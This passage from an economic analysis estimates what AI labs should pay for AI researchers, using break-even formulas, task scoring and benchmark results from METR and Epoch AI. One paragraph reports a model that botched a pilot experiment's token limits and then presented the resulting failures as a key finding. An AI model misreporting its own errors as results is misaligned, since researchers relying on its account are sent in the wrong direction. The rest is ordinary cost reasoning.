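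Supervision may increase just as AI researchers become more useful. Anthropic warned in a filing that it may "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company is reportedly considering requiring people to review and approve certain research tasks that its models now do automatically (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). If that raised supervision from 6 to 18 minutes an hour, the break-even price in the main example would fall from about $450 to $323.

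Experiments change the price much more. Let H be the cost of the researcher's experiments per hour of work, and A the cost of the AI's experiments per hour of running. Replacing the researcher saves q × H and adds A:

P = W(q − s) + qH − A

The 40-hour project in the previous section needed five test runs costing $60,000, so H is $1,500. That is also what a researcher who runs $3 million of experiments a year spends per working hour. An AI with a relative output of 0.8 would take 50 hours over the same project. Its break-even price depends on how many runs it needs:

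| AI's test runs | Experiments per AI hour | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $720 | $932 |
| 5 | $1,200 | $452 |
| 6 | $1,440 | $212 |
| 7 | $1,680 | −$29 |
| 10 | $2,400 | −$749 |

The break-even price for replacing the researcher with the AI halves if the AI makes one unnecessary run and falls to zero if it makes two. The price doubles if the AI makes two fewer runs than the researcher.

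The replacement test also treats the researcher's cost as money saved. A lab that keeps the researcher on the payroll gains only if the freed time goes to work worth at least $645 an hour. That is probably true at a lab that can't hire enough good people, but such a lab has less reason to replace anyone.

### Adding to the staff

If the lab keeps all its researchers and runs the AI as well, the wage no longer limits what the AI is worth. Let G be the value of the extra research from one hour of the AI's work:

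P = G − sW − A

W remains in the formula only because a person has to supervise. Estimating G is the hard part, but the 1% saving on the lab's compute bill from the earlier examples is a starting point.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense ran at about $17.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026, so saving 1% would be worth $179 million. If one AI researcher produced that saving by running continuously for a year, it would break even at about $20,400 an hour ($179 million divided by 8,760 hours).

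That bill is already out of date. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, while revenue itself grew by nearly half. The third-quarter rate is about $39.5 billion a year:

1% × $39.5 billion = about $395 million a year

$395 million ÷ 8,760 hours = about $45,000 an hour

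Next year's bill will probably be higher. Anthropic has commitments of $69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and nearly all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. One percent of the $69.8 billion would be about $80,000 an hour. But payments due in a year can differ from that year's expenses, so the third-quarter rate is the safer figure.

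The figure of $45,000 an hour holds only if the saving applies to every chip, lasts a full year, would not have happened without the AI, and turns into money. If all of that is true, even the $10,000 system would look cheap.

### Whether a saving turns into money

A lab that needs 1% fewer chips can't always stop paying for the ones it doesn't need. Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts require payment even for unused capacity, and Deutscher reports that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Only about $214 billion of its $895 billion in commitments includes termination rights it can use or conditions that must be met before the arrangement starts.

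The short-term part of the bill is easier to cut. About half of the third-quarter expense, $5 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which the company says costs significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. If the company gives up its most expensive chips first, needing 1% fewer chips cuts the bill by more than 1%. For example, if short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones, it would save about $147 million a quarter instead of $99 million.

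This advantage may not last, since Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity from data centres that partners run for it. Once long-term contracts cover nearly all of a lab's compute, greater efficiency will free up chips without lowering the bill. Those spare chips are valuable only if the lab has another use for them.

### Discounting the 1% figure

Few improvements apply to all of a lab's computing. Anthropic's spending supports research, model development, customers and its own use of Claude, but Anthropic doesn't publish the split. If Inference Magazine's guess for a typical lab applies, a method that made only the largest training run 1% cheaper would be worth about $9,000 an hour instead of $45,000, and one that did the same only for experiments would be worth $4,500. Differences between chips can also limit where an improvement applies. Anthropic uses Google's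 TPUs as well as capacity from several other suppliers, and engineers often have to rewrite low-level code for each kind of chip.

Improvements may not last long either. Some are specific to one model and become useless when the lab replaces it, which happens often. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 of Claude Opus, and the current version is 5.5. Others carry over to newer models, but a colleague might have found them a few months later anyway. In either case the lab should count only the months in which the AI made a difference. If that is three months, the $9,000 falls to $2,250.

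People also deserve some of the credit. A researcher may have noticed that the training run was slow, suggested where to look and rejected the AI's first two answers. The AI's share is what the lab would have lost without it. If the researcher could have made the same improvement alone six weeks later, the AI contributed about half of the three months' benefit. The table applies these discounts in turn.

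| Assumption | Value per hour of one AI researcher |
|---|---|
| One 1% saving on the whole bill, for a year | $45,000 |
| It applies to a fifth of the computing | $9,000 |
| It makes a difference for three months | $2,250 |
| People deserve half the credit | $1,130 |

Three ordinary discounts remove more than 97% of the value, leaving $1,130 an hour to cover supervision and experiments as well as the AI itself. With supervision at about $65 an hour and experiments at $1,200, as in the five-run project, the lab would lose about $140 an hour even if the AI cost nothing to run.

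One saving a year may be too low an expectation, however. An AI that runs all year could complete about 175 projects of 50 hours each. After the discounts, a successful one is worth about $9.9 million to the lab. To cover its running costs, supervision and experiments, one AI researcher would need this many successes a year:

| AI's cost per hour | Successful projects needed a year | Share of 175 projects |
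|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| $100 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| $1,000 | 2.0 | 1.1% |
| $10,000 | 10 | 5.7% |

The required success rate barely changes between $10 and $100 an hour, because experiments make up nearly all of the cost. Even at $1,000, only about one project in 87 has to succeed. A system that is really as good as a skilled researcher should easily reach that rate, but a system that can't find such savings never would.

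There is little public evidence on whether current systems can make training runs cheaper. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company, relays a report that the company's 15-person chip-design team uses Claude for engineering and design, but the report gave no figure for the time saved. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological datasets and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. That suggests that many agents searching at once can find something new, though finding an enzyme is a different problem from reducing training costs. Anthropic's warning about accelerated progress is more relevant, but it comes from the risk section of a share prospectus, where companies have legal reasons to mention even unlikely events. A larger compute bill raises the value of each success but not the chance of it, so a lab should base its expected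 number of successes on gains it has measured.

Some of the discounts may be too harsh. If a general training method made a difference for a year instead of three months, the $1,000 system would need only one success every two years. The calculation also leaves out the value of any work the AI does to make models better instead of cheaper, which is much of what researchers do.

### Whether the chips have a better use

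The best-use test matters most when chips are scarce. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense. But that expense includes research, and Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin. If only 60% of the computing served customers, each dollar of it brought in:

$1.72 ÷ 0.6 = about $2.87

An AI researcher that costs $1,000 an hour to run and runs $1,200 of experiments in that time uses $2,200 of computing an hour. At the average rate, that computing would bring in about $6,300 from customers. The AI's research is the better use of the chips only if it is worth at least that much plus the cost of supervision. A lab that already values the AI's tokens at API prices has counted the lost revenue on them, so it should make this adjustment only for the experiments.

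A few more chips would probably earn less than the average, because the lab serves its most valuable customers first and extra capacity may go to people who pay less or use a free service. How much the extra chips earn depends on whether customers are waiting for them.

There are signs that they were in the third quarter. Deutscher reports that Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute because demand was higher than it had expected. A company that does this must think one more chip is worth at least the short-term price, so that price is a reasonable minimum for the opportunity cost. Sacra also estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue kept growing, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October.

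The shortage could end quickly, though. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and other products is nearing saturation. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company must still pay for its capacity. If many left, the lab would be paying for capacity it couldn't sell, and using it to run an AI researcher would cost little more than the electricity. A system that failed the best-use test one quarter could therefore pass it easily the next.

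Even when serving customers isn't a better use of the chips, running other experiments may be. In the earlier example, five chips could run an experiment worth $50 an hour, or $10 per chip. An AI that costs $100 an hour to run uses about 56 chips, which could otherwise do $560 worth of research an hour. Since the break-even price is about $450 an hour, the AI would pass the replacement test at its running cost but fail it at its opportunity cost.

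### Five AI researchers for a year

Even at a high price, a handful of AI researchers is a small expense for a large lab. The table shows the cost of running five of them day and night for a year, compared with the $1.29 million that Anthropic's average employee costs and with the $39.5 billion compute bill. The last column adds supervision and experiments, at the same rates as before.

| Cost per hour | Five for a year | Equivalent in average employees | Share of compute bill | Share with supervision and experiments |
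|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.44 million | 0.3 | 0.001% | 0.14% |
| $100 | $4.4 million | 3.4 | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| $1,000 | $43.8 million | 34 | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| $10,000 | $438 million | 340 | 1.1% | 1.25% |

To pay for themselves, the five instances would together have to save those same shares of the compute bill. At $1,000 an hour, they would have to cut the bill by 0.25% for a year, or achieve something else of equal value.

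The employee column is more useful for the replacement test. Five AI researchers with a relative output of 0.8 would do about 35,000 hours of a researcher's work in a year, as much as 17.5 people. Supervising them would take 4,380 hours, or 2.2 people, leaving a net gain of about 15 people's work. The lab would pay as much for this as it pays for 3.4 people if the price were $100 an hour, or 34 people if it were $1,000.

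The supervision would be awkward to organise, because the AIs work through nights and weekends and their supervisors don't. An AI that needs an answer at midnight on Friday might wait until Monday. It would use few chips while waiting, but would finish much less work than assumed in the table.

### From the first to the fifth

The fifth AI researcher is usually worth less than the first, because the lab gives the first one the best available task. Suppose the first is worth $1,500 an hour after subtracting the costs of supervision and experiments, and each additional one is worth 80% as much as the one before. All five cost $1,000 an hour to run.

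| AI researcher | Value per hour | Gain or loss at $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1,500 | +$500 |
| Second | $1,200 | +$200 |
| Third | $960 | −$40 |
| Fourth | $768 | −$232 |
| Fifth | $614 | −$386 |

The five are worth $1,008 an hour on average, so a manager who looked only at the average would run them all and gain $42 an hour in total. Running just two would gain $700 an hour. The lab should keep adding AI researchers only while the next one is worth more than it costs.

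How quickly the value of each additional copy falls depends partly on how the lab divides the work. Copies of one model tend to think of similar ideas. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of solving a problem. If their attempts were independent, five copies would have an 83% chance of solving it, but the fifth would add only 7 percentage points. If all five always tried the same thing, the chance would stay at 30%. Giving each copy a different problem avoids this waste, as long as the lab has five good problems.

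A shared supervisor is another limit. One person may easily answer questions from two AIs, but with five, some will have to wait. But the second AI could be worth more than the first if it checked the first one's work well enough to save a person's time.

### Getting there sooner

Research may be worth more to a lab if it arrives before a competitor's. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to rivals unless AI can speed up its own development. He also thinks the company grew more slowly in the third quarter partly because its models were weaker relative to competitors'. Anthropic attributes its growth since 2025 to new models and products. So the timing of a release can affect revenue, though no outsider can say by how much.

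The value of a day can be estimated by assuming how much a new model would add. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. Suppose its next model would raise that by 10%, and compute took 58% of the extra revenue, as it did of revenue as a whole:

$184 million × 10% × 42% = about $7.7 million a day

Five AI researchers at $1,000 an hour cost about $99 million a year, including supervision and experiments. They would pay for themselves if they brought the release forward by 13 days. The release would have to come about eight days earlier at $100 an hour, and about 64 days earlier at $10,000.

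The AI brings a release forward only if it speeds up whatever step is holding the release up, so saving 13 days of research may not bring it forward by 13 days. If the lab is waiting for a data centre to open, or for a three-month training run to finish, extra research in the meantime may improve the model without changing its release date. Safety testing can also set the date.

A lead lasts only until competitors catch up. If every lab runs five AI researchers and releases its next model two weeks earlier, none gains on the others. Each may still be right to spend the money, because it would fall behind if it alone refused, but much of the labs' combined spending may cancel out. A lab that includes the value of an earlier release would count some of the benefit twice if it also included the full value of the research that made the release possible.

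### Whether to count training

The cost of training the model doesn't belong in the calculation if the lab has already trained it or is going to train it for its customers anyway. In either case, the cost is the same whether or not the lab runs five copies on its own research.

Training counts when the lab would do it only for the sake of the AI researchers. Suppose it costs $1 billion and the model is useful for a year:

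$1 billion ÷ (5 × 8,760 hours) = about $22,800 an hour

Five copies could hardly ever justify that cost, but spreading it across 5,000 copies would reduce it to about $23 an hour per copy. Running only a handful therefore makes sense mainly if the lab has other reasons to build the model.

Labs may also pay for extra training that makes an existing model better at research. If this costs $20 million, spreading it over five copies for a year adds about $460 to each copy's hourly cost, which is more than the entire $450 break-even price in the main replacement example. If a better model replaced this one after six months, the training would add over $900 an hour. Once the lab has paid for the training, it should ignore the $20 million and keep running the copies as long as each hour's work is worth more than that hour costs to run.

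## Choosing the research tasks that pay first

The break-even price depends heavily on the job the lab gives the AI. In two hours, the AI can save tens of thousands of dollars by repairing a broken training run, but very little by polishing a status report. A lab that runs only a few expensive instances should therefore choose their work carefully.

### What makes a task worth a high price

Cheap checking matters for almost every task. In the earlier eight-hour example, checking made up most of the cost of an accepted result. If a program can compare the new code's output with the old code's, most of the checking cost disappears. Models also tend to be better at checkable work, because developers can train them on it by rewarding right answers automatically. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and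 mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

An improvement's value depends as much as before on the number of chips it applies to. At $2 per chip-hour, a 1% gain is worth $2,000 an hour on 100,000 chips and $2 an hour on 100 chips.

Large experiments reduce how much a lab can justify paying for an AI researcher, because the lab has to fund them before anyone knows whether the idea works. If the AI can test its work on a few chips, the lab risks little more than the cost of running the AI.

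Delays are expensive when many people are waiting. Ten idle researchers cost $6,450 an hour at $645 each, though most would find other work. When something breaks at OpenAI, engineers default to a high-speed mode of Codex, the company's coding agent, because the problem can get worse while they wait for an answer. OpenAI says this has cut investigations from hours to minutes.

Finally, the lab can pay more for a task if an unnoticed error would do little harm. If a status report contains a wrong number, someone just has to correct it, but a wrong setting in a large training run can waste a week of computing.

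### A short scoring procedure

The lab gives each task 0, 1 or 2 points for each feature:

| Feature | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the gain applies to | Over 100,000 | 1,000 to 100,000 | Under 1,000 |
| People waiting for the result | Ten or more | Two to nine | One or none |
| Checking time, compared with doing the task by hand | Under a tenth | A tenth to a half | Over half, or nobody can tell for months |
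| Experiments per hour of the AI's work | Under $100 | $100 to $1,000 | Over $1,000 |
| Damage from an unnoticed error | Under $5,000 | $5,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |

It then combines the points:

1. Add the points for chips and people. This is the task's value, from 0 to 4.
2. Add the points for checking, experiments and damage. This is its ease, from 0 to 6.
3. Multiply value by ease.
4. If checking scored 0, let the AI advise but leave the decision to a person.

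Multiplying stops an easy but unimportant task from outranking an important one. The cut-offs suit a lab about the size of Anthropic, and a smaller lab would set the chip counts lower. The score describes only the task, so the lab still has to find out whether its AI can do it.

### Scoring six kinds of work

Epoch AI has published a classification of frontier AI research work, inspired by the O*NET system for classifying jobs. It divides the work into six phases: decide what to work on, design ideas and specifications, build code and datasets, run training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate them. OpenAI used the classification in September 2026 to sort the work its researchers gave to agents. The table scores at least one task from each phase.

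| Phase | Task | Chips | People | Checking | Experiments | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Setting priorities | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Design | Proposing a new training method | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Build | Writing faster low-level code | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Build | Writing evaluations | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Run | Monitoring a training run | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
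| Run | Debugging a failed run | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Analyse | Interpreting one experiment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Communicate | Writing a status report | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 × 6 = 0 |

Debugging gets full marks for experiments because the lab tests a fix by restarting a run it wanted anyway. Monitoring gets full marks for damage as long as the AI can only raise an alarm and can't stop the run. If it misses a failure overnight, the lab is no worse off than if nobody had been watching.

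Low-level code, which controls how the chips carry out the arithmetic of training, is easy to test. But it gets no points for damage, because a small rounding error that passed the tests could spoil a large run. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, also lose points because a misleading one can cause a team to put the wrong method into its next model.

The status report scores 0, but an AI that writes it in a few minutes still saves a researcher an hour or two. A cheap model can write it, so there is little reason to use an expensive one.

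### From scores to prices

For the most promising tasks, the lab should replace the score with a price. A failed run on 2,000 chips is a good example. The idle chips cost $4,000 an hour. If ten researchers are waiting and each loses half their time, that adds $3,225. Suppose an engineer would find the fault in eight hours, and an AI working alongside has an even chance of finding it in two. The AI saves three hours on average, and someone spends half an hour confirming its fix:

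3 hours × $7,225 = $21,675

($21,675 − $323) ÷ 2 hours of running = about $10,700 an hour

Even the $10,000 system would pay for itself here. If the lab could give the idle chips other work, the price would fall to about $4,700. But large runs don't fail every day, so this justifies using an expensive system for a few hours at a time rather than all year.

Monitoring is worth less per hour. Suppose the same run fails one night in ten, and each failure wastes four hours of computing, or $16,000. That averages $200 for each hour of an eight-hour night. An AI that catches 80% of failures saves $160 an hour, or $152 after subtracting $8 if a false alarm takes an hour of someone's time every ten nights. But the AI needs to look at the run for only about six minutes in each hour, so the break-even price for an hour of the AI's running time is ten times as high, about $1,500.

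For faster code, suppose the AI spends 50 hours on each attempt. A 1% gain on 100,000 chips is worth $4.38 million over three months, or $2.19 million if people again deserve half the credit. Suppose a quarter of attempts produce working code, about the success rate OpenAI found for inference and serving code, and one in ten of those achieves the 1% gain. With six minutes of supervision an hour:

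$2.19 million × 2.5% ÷ 50 hours − $65 = about $1,030 an hour

Having the AI write an evaluation mostly saves a person's time. Suppose a researcher would need 40 hours, worth $25,800, to write one. The AI takes ten hours per attempt, an expert needs 12 hours to check whether each attempt measures the right thing, and one attempt in three is good enough. Each usable evaluation then takes an average of 36 hours of checking, which uses up nearly all the saving, so the break-even price is only about $86 per AI hour.

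An AI's value in developing new training methods depends almost entirely on how often its ideas work. Suppose each proposal takes 50 hours of the AI's time, $60,000 of test runs and five hours of supervision, and is worth $9.9 million if it succeeds, as in the earlier estimate. If one proposal in 200 works, the lab loses about $275 for each hour the AI works, even if the AI is free. The AI is worth about $720 an hour if one in 100 works, and about $8,600 an hour if one in 20 does.

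The value of setting priorities varies more than that of any other task. If experiments take a tenth of a $39.5 billion compute bill, choosing them 1% better is worth $39.5 million a year. An AI that achieved this in 1,000 hours a year would be worth $39,500 an hour. If it made the choices 1% worse, it would cost the lab just as much, and the lab might not find out whether its choices had improved or worsened.

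| Task | Score | Break-even price per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a failed run | 15 | $10,700 |
| Monitoring a training run | 12 | $1,500 |
| Writing faster low-level code | 8 | $1,030 |
| Writing evaluations | 6 | $86 |
| Setting priorities | 6 | −$39,500 to $39,500 |
| Proposing a new training method | 2 | −$275 to $8,600 |

These prices are based on invented but plausible inputs, and a lab would have to substitute its own. Still, the two tasks that score 0 for checking are the ones whose price could be very high or negative.

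### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

OpenAI's data shows which of these tasks researchers chose to hand to coding agents. The company applied Epoch AI's categories to the tokens its research organisation's agents used between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category then grew, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

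An earlier study, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), also found that engineering and coding was the largest category for the company's data science and research staff. The median member of the research department produced 56 times as many tokens with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025.

Researchers went to fewer office hours and posted less in one of the main internal channels for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. This drop fits the high score for debugging, since a researcher with a broken experiment can see at once whether the agent's fix works.

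Token counts, however, understate the influence of planning. A one-page plan is about 670 tokens, which a busy coding instance writes in a minute, so an agent could influence an important decision without using a noticeable share of all tokens. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or pause a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development".

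### Competing with a cheaper agent

Researchers already use agents for these tasks, so an expensive system has to be compared with a cheap agent as well as with a person. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) remarks that many tasks already don't justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, let alone a more expensive successor.

For example, suppose a $10 monitoring agent catches 80% of overnight failures and a $1,000 system would catch 95%. Catching the extra 15% is worth $30 for each hour of the night, or $300 for each hour the system runs. The lab should keep the cheap agent, even though the expensive system would pay for itself if there were no alternative.

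Low-level code gives the opposite result. If the expensive system produced working code in three-quarters of attempts instead of a quarter, it would add about $2,190 an hour more value than the cheap agent, over twice its own price. The best first tasks for an expensive AI are therefore valuable, checkable ones that cheaper agents usually fail. For debugging, the lab could start both agents at once, since waiting for the cheap one to fail would waste the time the lab is trying to save.

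The most capable model overall may also be the wrong one for a particular task. Kan and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks in fields including chip design, AI research and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

### How well models do each kind of work

METR's November 2026 evaluation covered both checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues found that, on coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. The 27-hour time horizon also comes from checkable tasks. These results support giving an AI the low-level code, although METR's tasks are tidier than a lab's own software.

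For one of the harder-to-score tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations for its research. The METR staff who scored the evaluations considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

If none of the AI's evaluations were good enough, the lab in the earlier example would lose $774 for every hour the AI ran, in the expert's checking time alone. But METR's task was harder than many lab tasks, because the models had to decide what was worth testing. A researcher who has already decided what to test can ask an AI to write the questions and the code.

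Models are also getting better at tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". METR had only a few judgement tasks, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are also estimates.

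Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against the standards it sets for employees, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task to a model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work.

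The mistakes were sometimes serious. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a lab, a mistake like that could send a team in the wrong direction, so interpreting even a small experiment doesn't get full marks for damage.

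In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Fable 5.2, though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

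An AI that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements models meet may be the easier ones, and that a person still has to find and fix each mistake. If an eight-hour analysis takes three hours to check and repair, the AI saves five hours, worth $3,225. If checking and repair take nine hours, it would have been faster to do the analysis from scratch.

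Once a model can do a task to the required standard, most of that repair work disappears. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A lab should therefore rescore its tasks whenever it gets a new model.

Having one model judge another's work is a risky way to save on checking for open-ended tasks. Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The method is safer when the second model can run the code and see whether it works.

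### Whether to buy judgement first

There is a strong argument for using an expensive AI to decide what to try, even though models are weaker at it. Labs already have more ideas than they can test, so choosing better ones may help more than writing code faster. In the example of new training methods, raising the success rate from one in 200 to one in 20 turned a loss into a gain of $8,600 an hour. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, which would make good judgement even more valuable.

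But those gains depend on the AI having better judgement than the people it replaces, and results from METR and Epoch AI suggest that it usually doesn't yet. The most favourable evidence is Claude Mythos Preview's 64% score in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions. That level of judgement is useful in an adviser, but the comparison covered particular decisions within projects, which are easier than planning a lab's research for a year.

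Because judgement is so valuable, a lab also has reason to give the AI other work. If a researcher spends 30 hours a week writing code and fixing broken runs and ten choosing what to try, an AI that does half of the coding and fixing frees 15 hours a week for choosing. The lab gets more good judgement from the researcher without having to rely on the AI's.

There are signs that research can speed up this way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. So AI has been very useful despite its weak judgement, at a lab whose staff supply the judgement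 themselves. The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A lab can test cheaply whether its AI has good judgement. Before running two competing experiments, it can ask the AI and a researcher to predict separately which will do better, then compare their predictions with the results. If the AI costs $1,000 an hour and takes six minutes per prediction, 100 predictions cost $10,000, less than a single $12,000 test run. About 100 pairs of experiments would usually be enough to tell a 64% success rate from guessing, but showing that the AI was five percentage points better than the researchers could take a thousand or more.

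This tests the AI only on experiments that people have already thought of. If it does well, the lab could let it choose a small share of the experiments, perhaps 5%, and see whether those succeed more often than the rest.

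## Deciding when to stop paying for the AI

An AI may pay for itself early in a task and then stop doing so. Suppose a lab asks an agent to speed up a training program. On the first day the agent replaces some slow library calls, adjusts a few settings and makes the program 5% faster. It spends the next week trying hundreds of small variations and gains almost nothing. A researcher given the same task might still be reading the code on the first day, but have a new method by the end of the month. The lab would like to use the agent on the first day and the researcher after that, so it needs to know when to switch.

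### Why the gains run out

RE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark that gave AI research problems to both agents and human experts, had already shown this pattern. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. RE-Bench also compared scores by spending, but it left out the cost of experiments.

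Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the pattern by treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly for the money but reaches only the low branches. A person picks slowly but can reach every branch. The share of apples left on the tree is:

apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and the agent can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

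Suppose a program has 100 possible improvements of equal value, and the agent can reach 10 of them. Per $1,000 spent, r_A is 1 and r_H is 0.01, so a person finds about 1% of all remaining improvements, while the agent finds about 63% of the remaining ones it can reach.

| Spending | Improvements found by the agent alone | Found by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| $2,400 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
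| $5,000 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| $10,500 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| $20,000 | 10.0 | 18.1 |

For the first $1,000 the lab spends, the agent finds six times as many improvements as a person. With another $10,000, the agent would find 3.7 more improvements, while a person would find 8.9 more.

Running the agent again doesn't help much. A second $2,400 run that starts where the first ended would find only 0.8 of an improvement, because the first run has already found most of the easy ones. One agent may therefore be worth a week of a researcher's time while two are worth less than two weeks. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth about a week of professional work on programs that people had already optimised heavily, though elsewhere in the same note they say about a month.

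A better agent can find improvements that earlier agents couldn't, so each new generation should bring a jump in progress and then another stall. The difficulty of finding improvements also differs between kinds of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to struggle more with the main training run, where testing whether an idea works at scale is slow and expensive, than with prompts and the software around an agent, where each test is cheap.

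The model is deliberately simple. It assumes the search is blind, though people can focus on promising places. It also leaves out people who use agents as tools, and new methods that create easy follow-up work for an agent.

### Where to stop

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person achieves more for the same money. In the example, the horizon is about $10,500. Unlike a time horizon, it includes the cost of the agent's tokens and experiments.

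A lab shouldn't keep running the agent until it reaches the horizon. By then, the agent's average return is still as good as a person's, but only because it found so much at the start. The lab should stop when the next dollar would buy as much from a person, which is the replacement test applied to one dollar at a time. Cunningham and Shetty derive that point from their equation:

stopping point = (1 ÷ r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ) r_H)]

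$1,000 × ln[(0.1 × 0.99) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01)] = $1,000 × ln 11 = about $2,400

At $2,400 of spending, the agent and a person are both finding improvements at a rate of 0.91 per $1,000. After that, the agent's rate falls much faster than the person's. With a budget of $10,500, either one alone would find 10 improvements. If the lab spent $2,400 on the agent and the remaining $8,100 on a person, it would get about 16.

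Getting the agent's 9.1 improvements from a person would have cost about $9,500, so using the agent first saves $7,100. A larger budget doesn't change when to stop paying for the agent, so all the extra money should go to people.

The lab should stop sooner if the agent costs more to run. At five times the price, the lab should spend about $3,700 on the agent and stop after 5.3 improvements instead of 9.1. At ten times the price, it should spend nothing on the agent, because even the first dollar would buy no more improvement than a dollar spent on a person.

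If an agent could reach the whole tree and found improvements more cheaply than a person, it would stay ahead at every budget, and there would be no expenditure horizon.

### The human side of the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, where entrants train a small language model to a fixed score as quickly as they can on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimates the total human effort at $250,000, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

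To compare agents with people, METR first had to estimate what people's improvements cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. That is between 14 and 15 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Those estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, and METR raised them by 58% because they were too low for the six records it could check. The result was 16 hours:

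16 hours × $150 = $2,400 for each 1%

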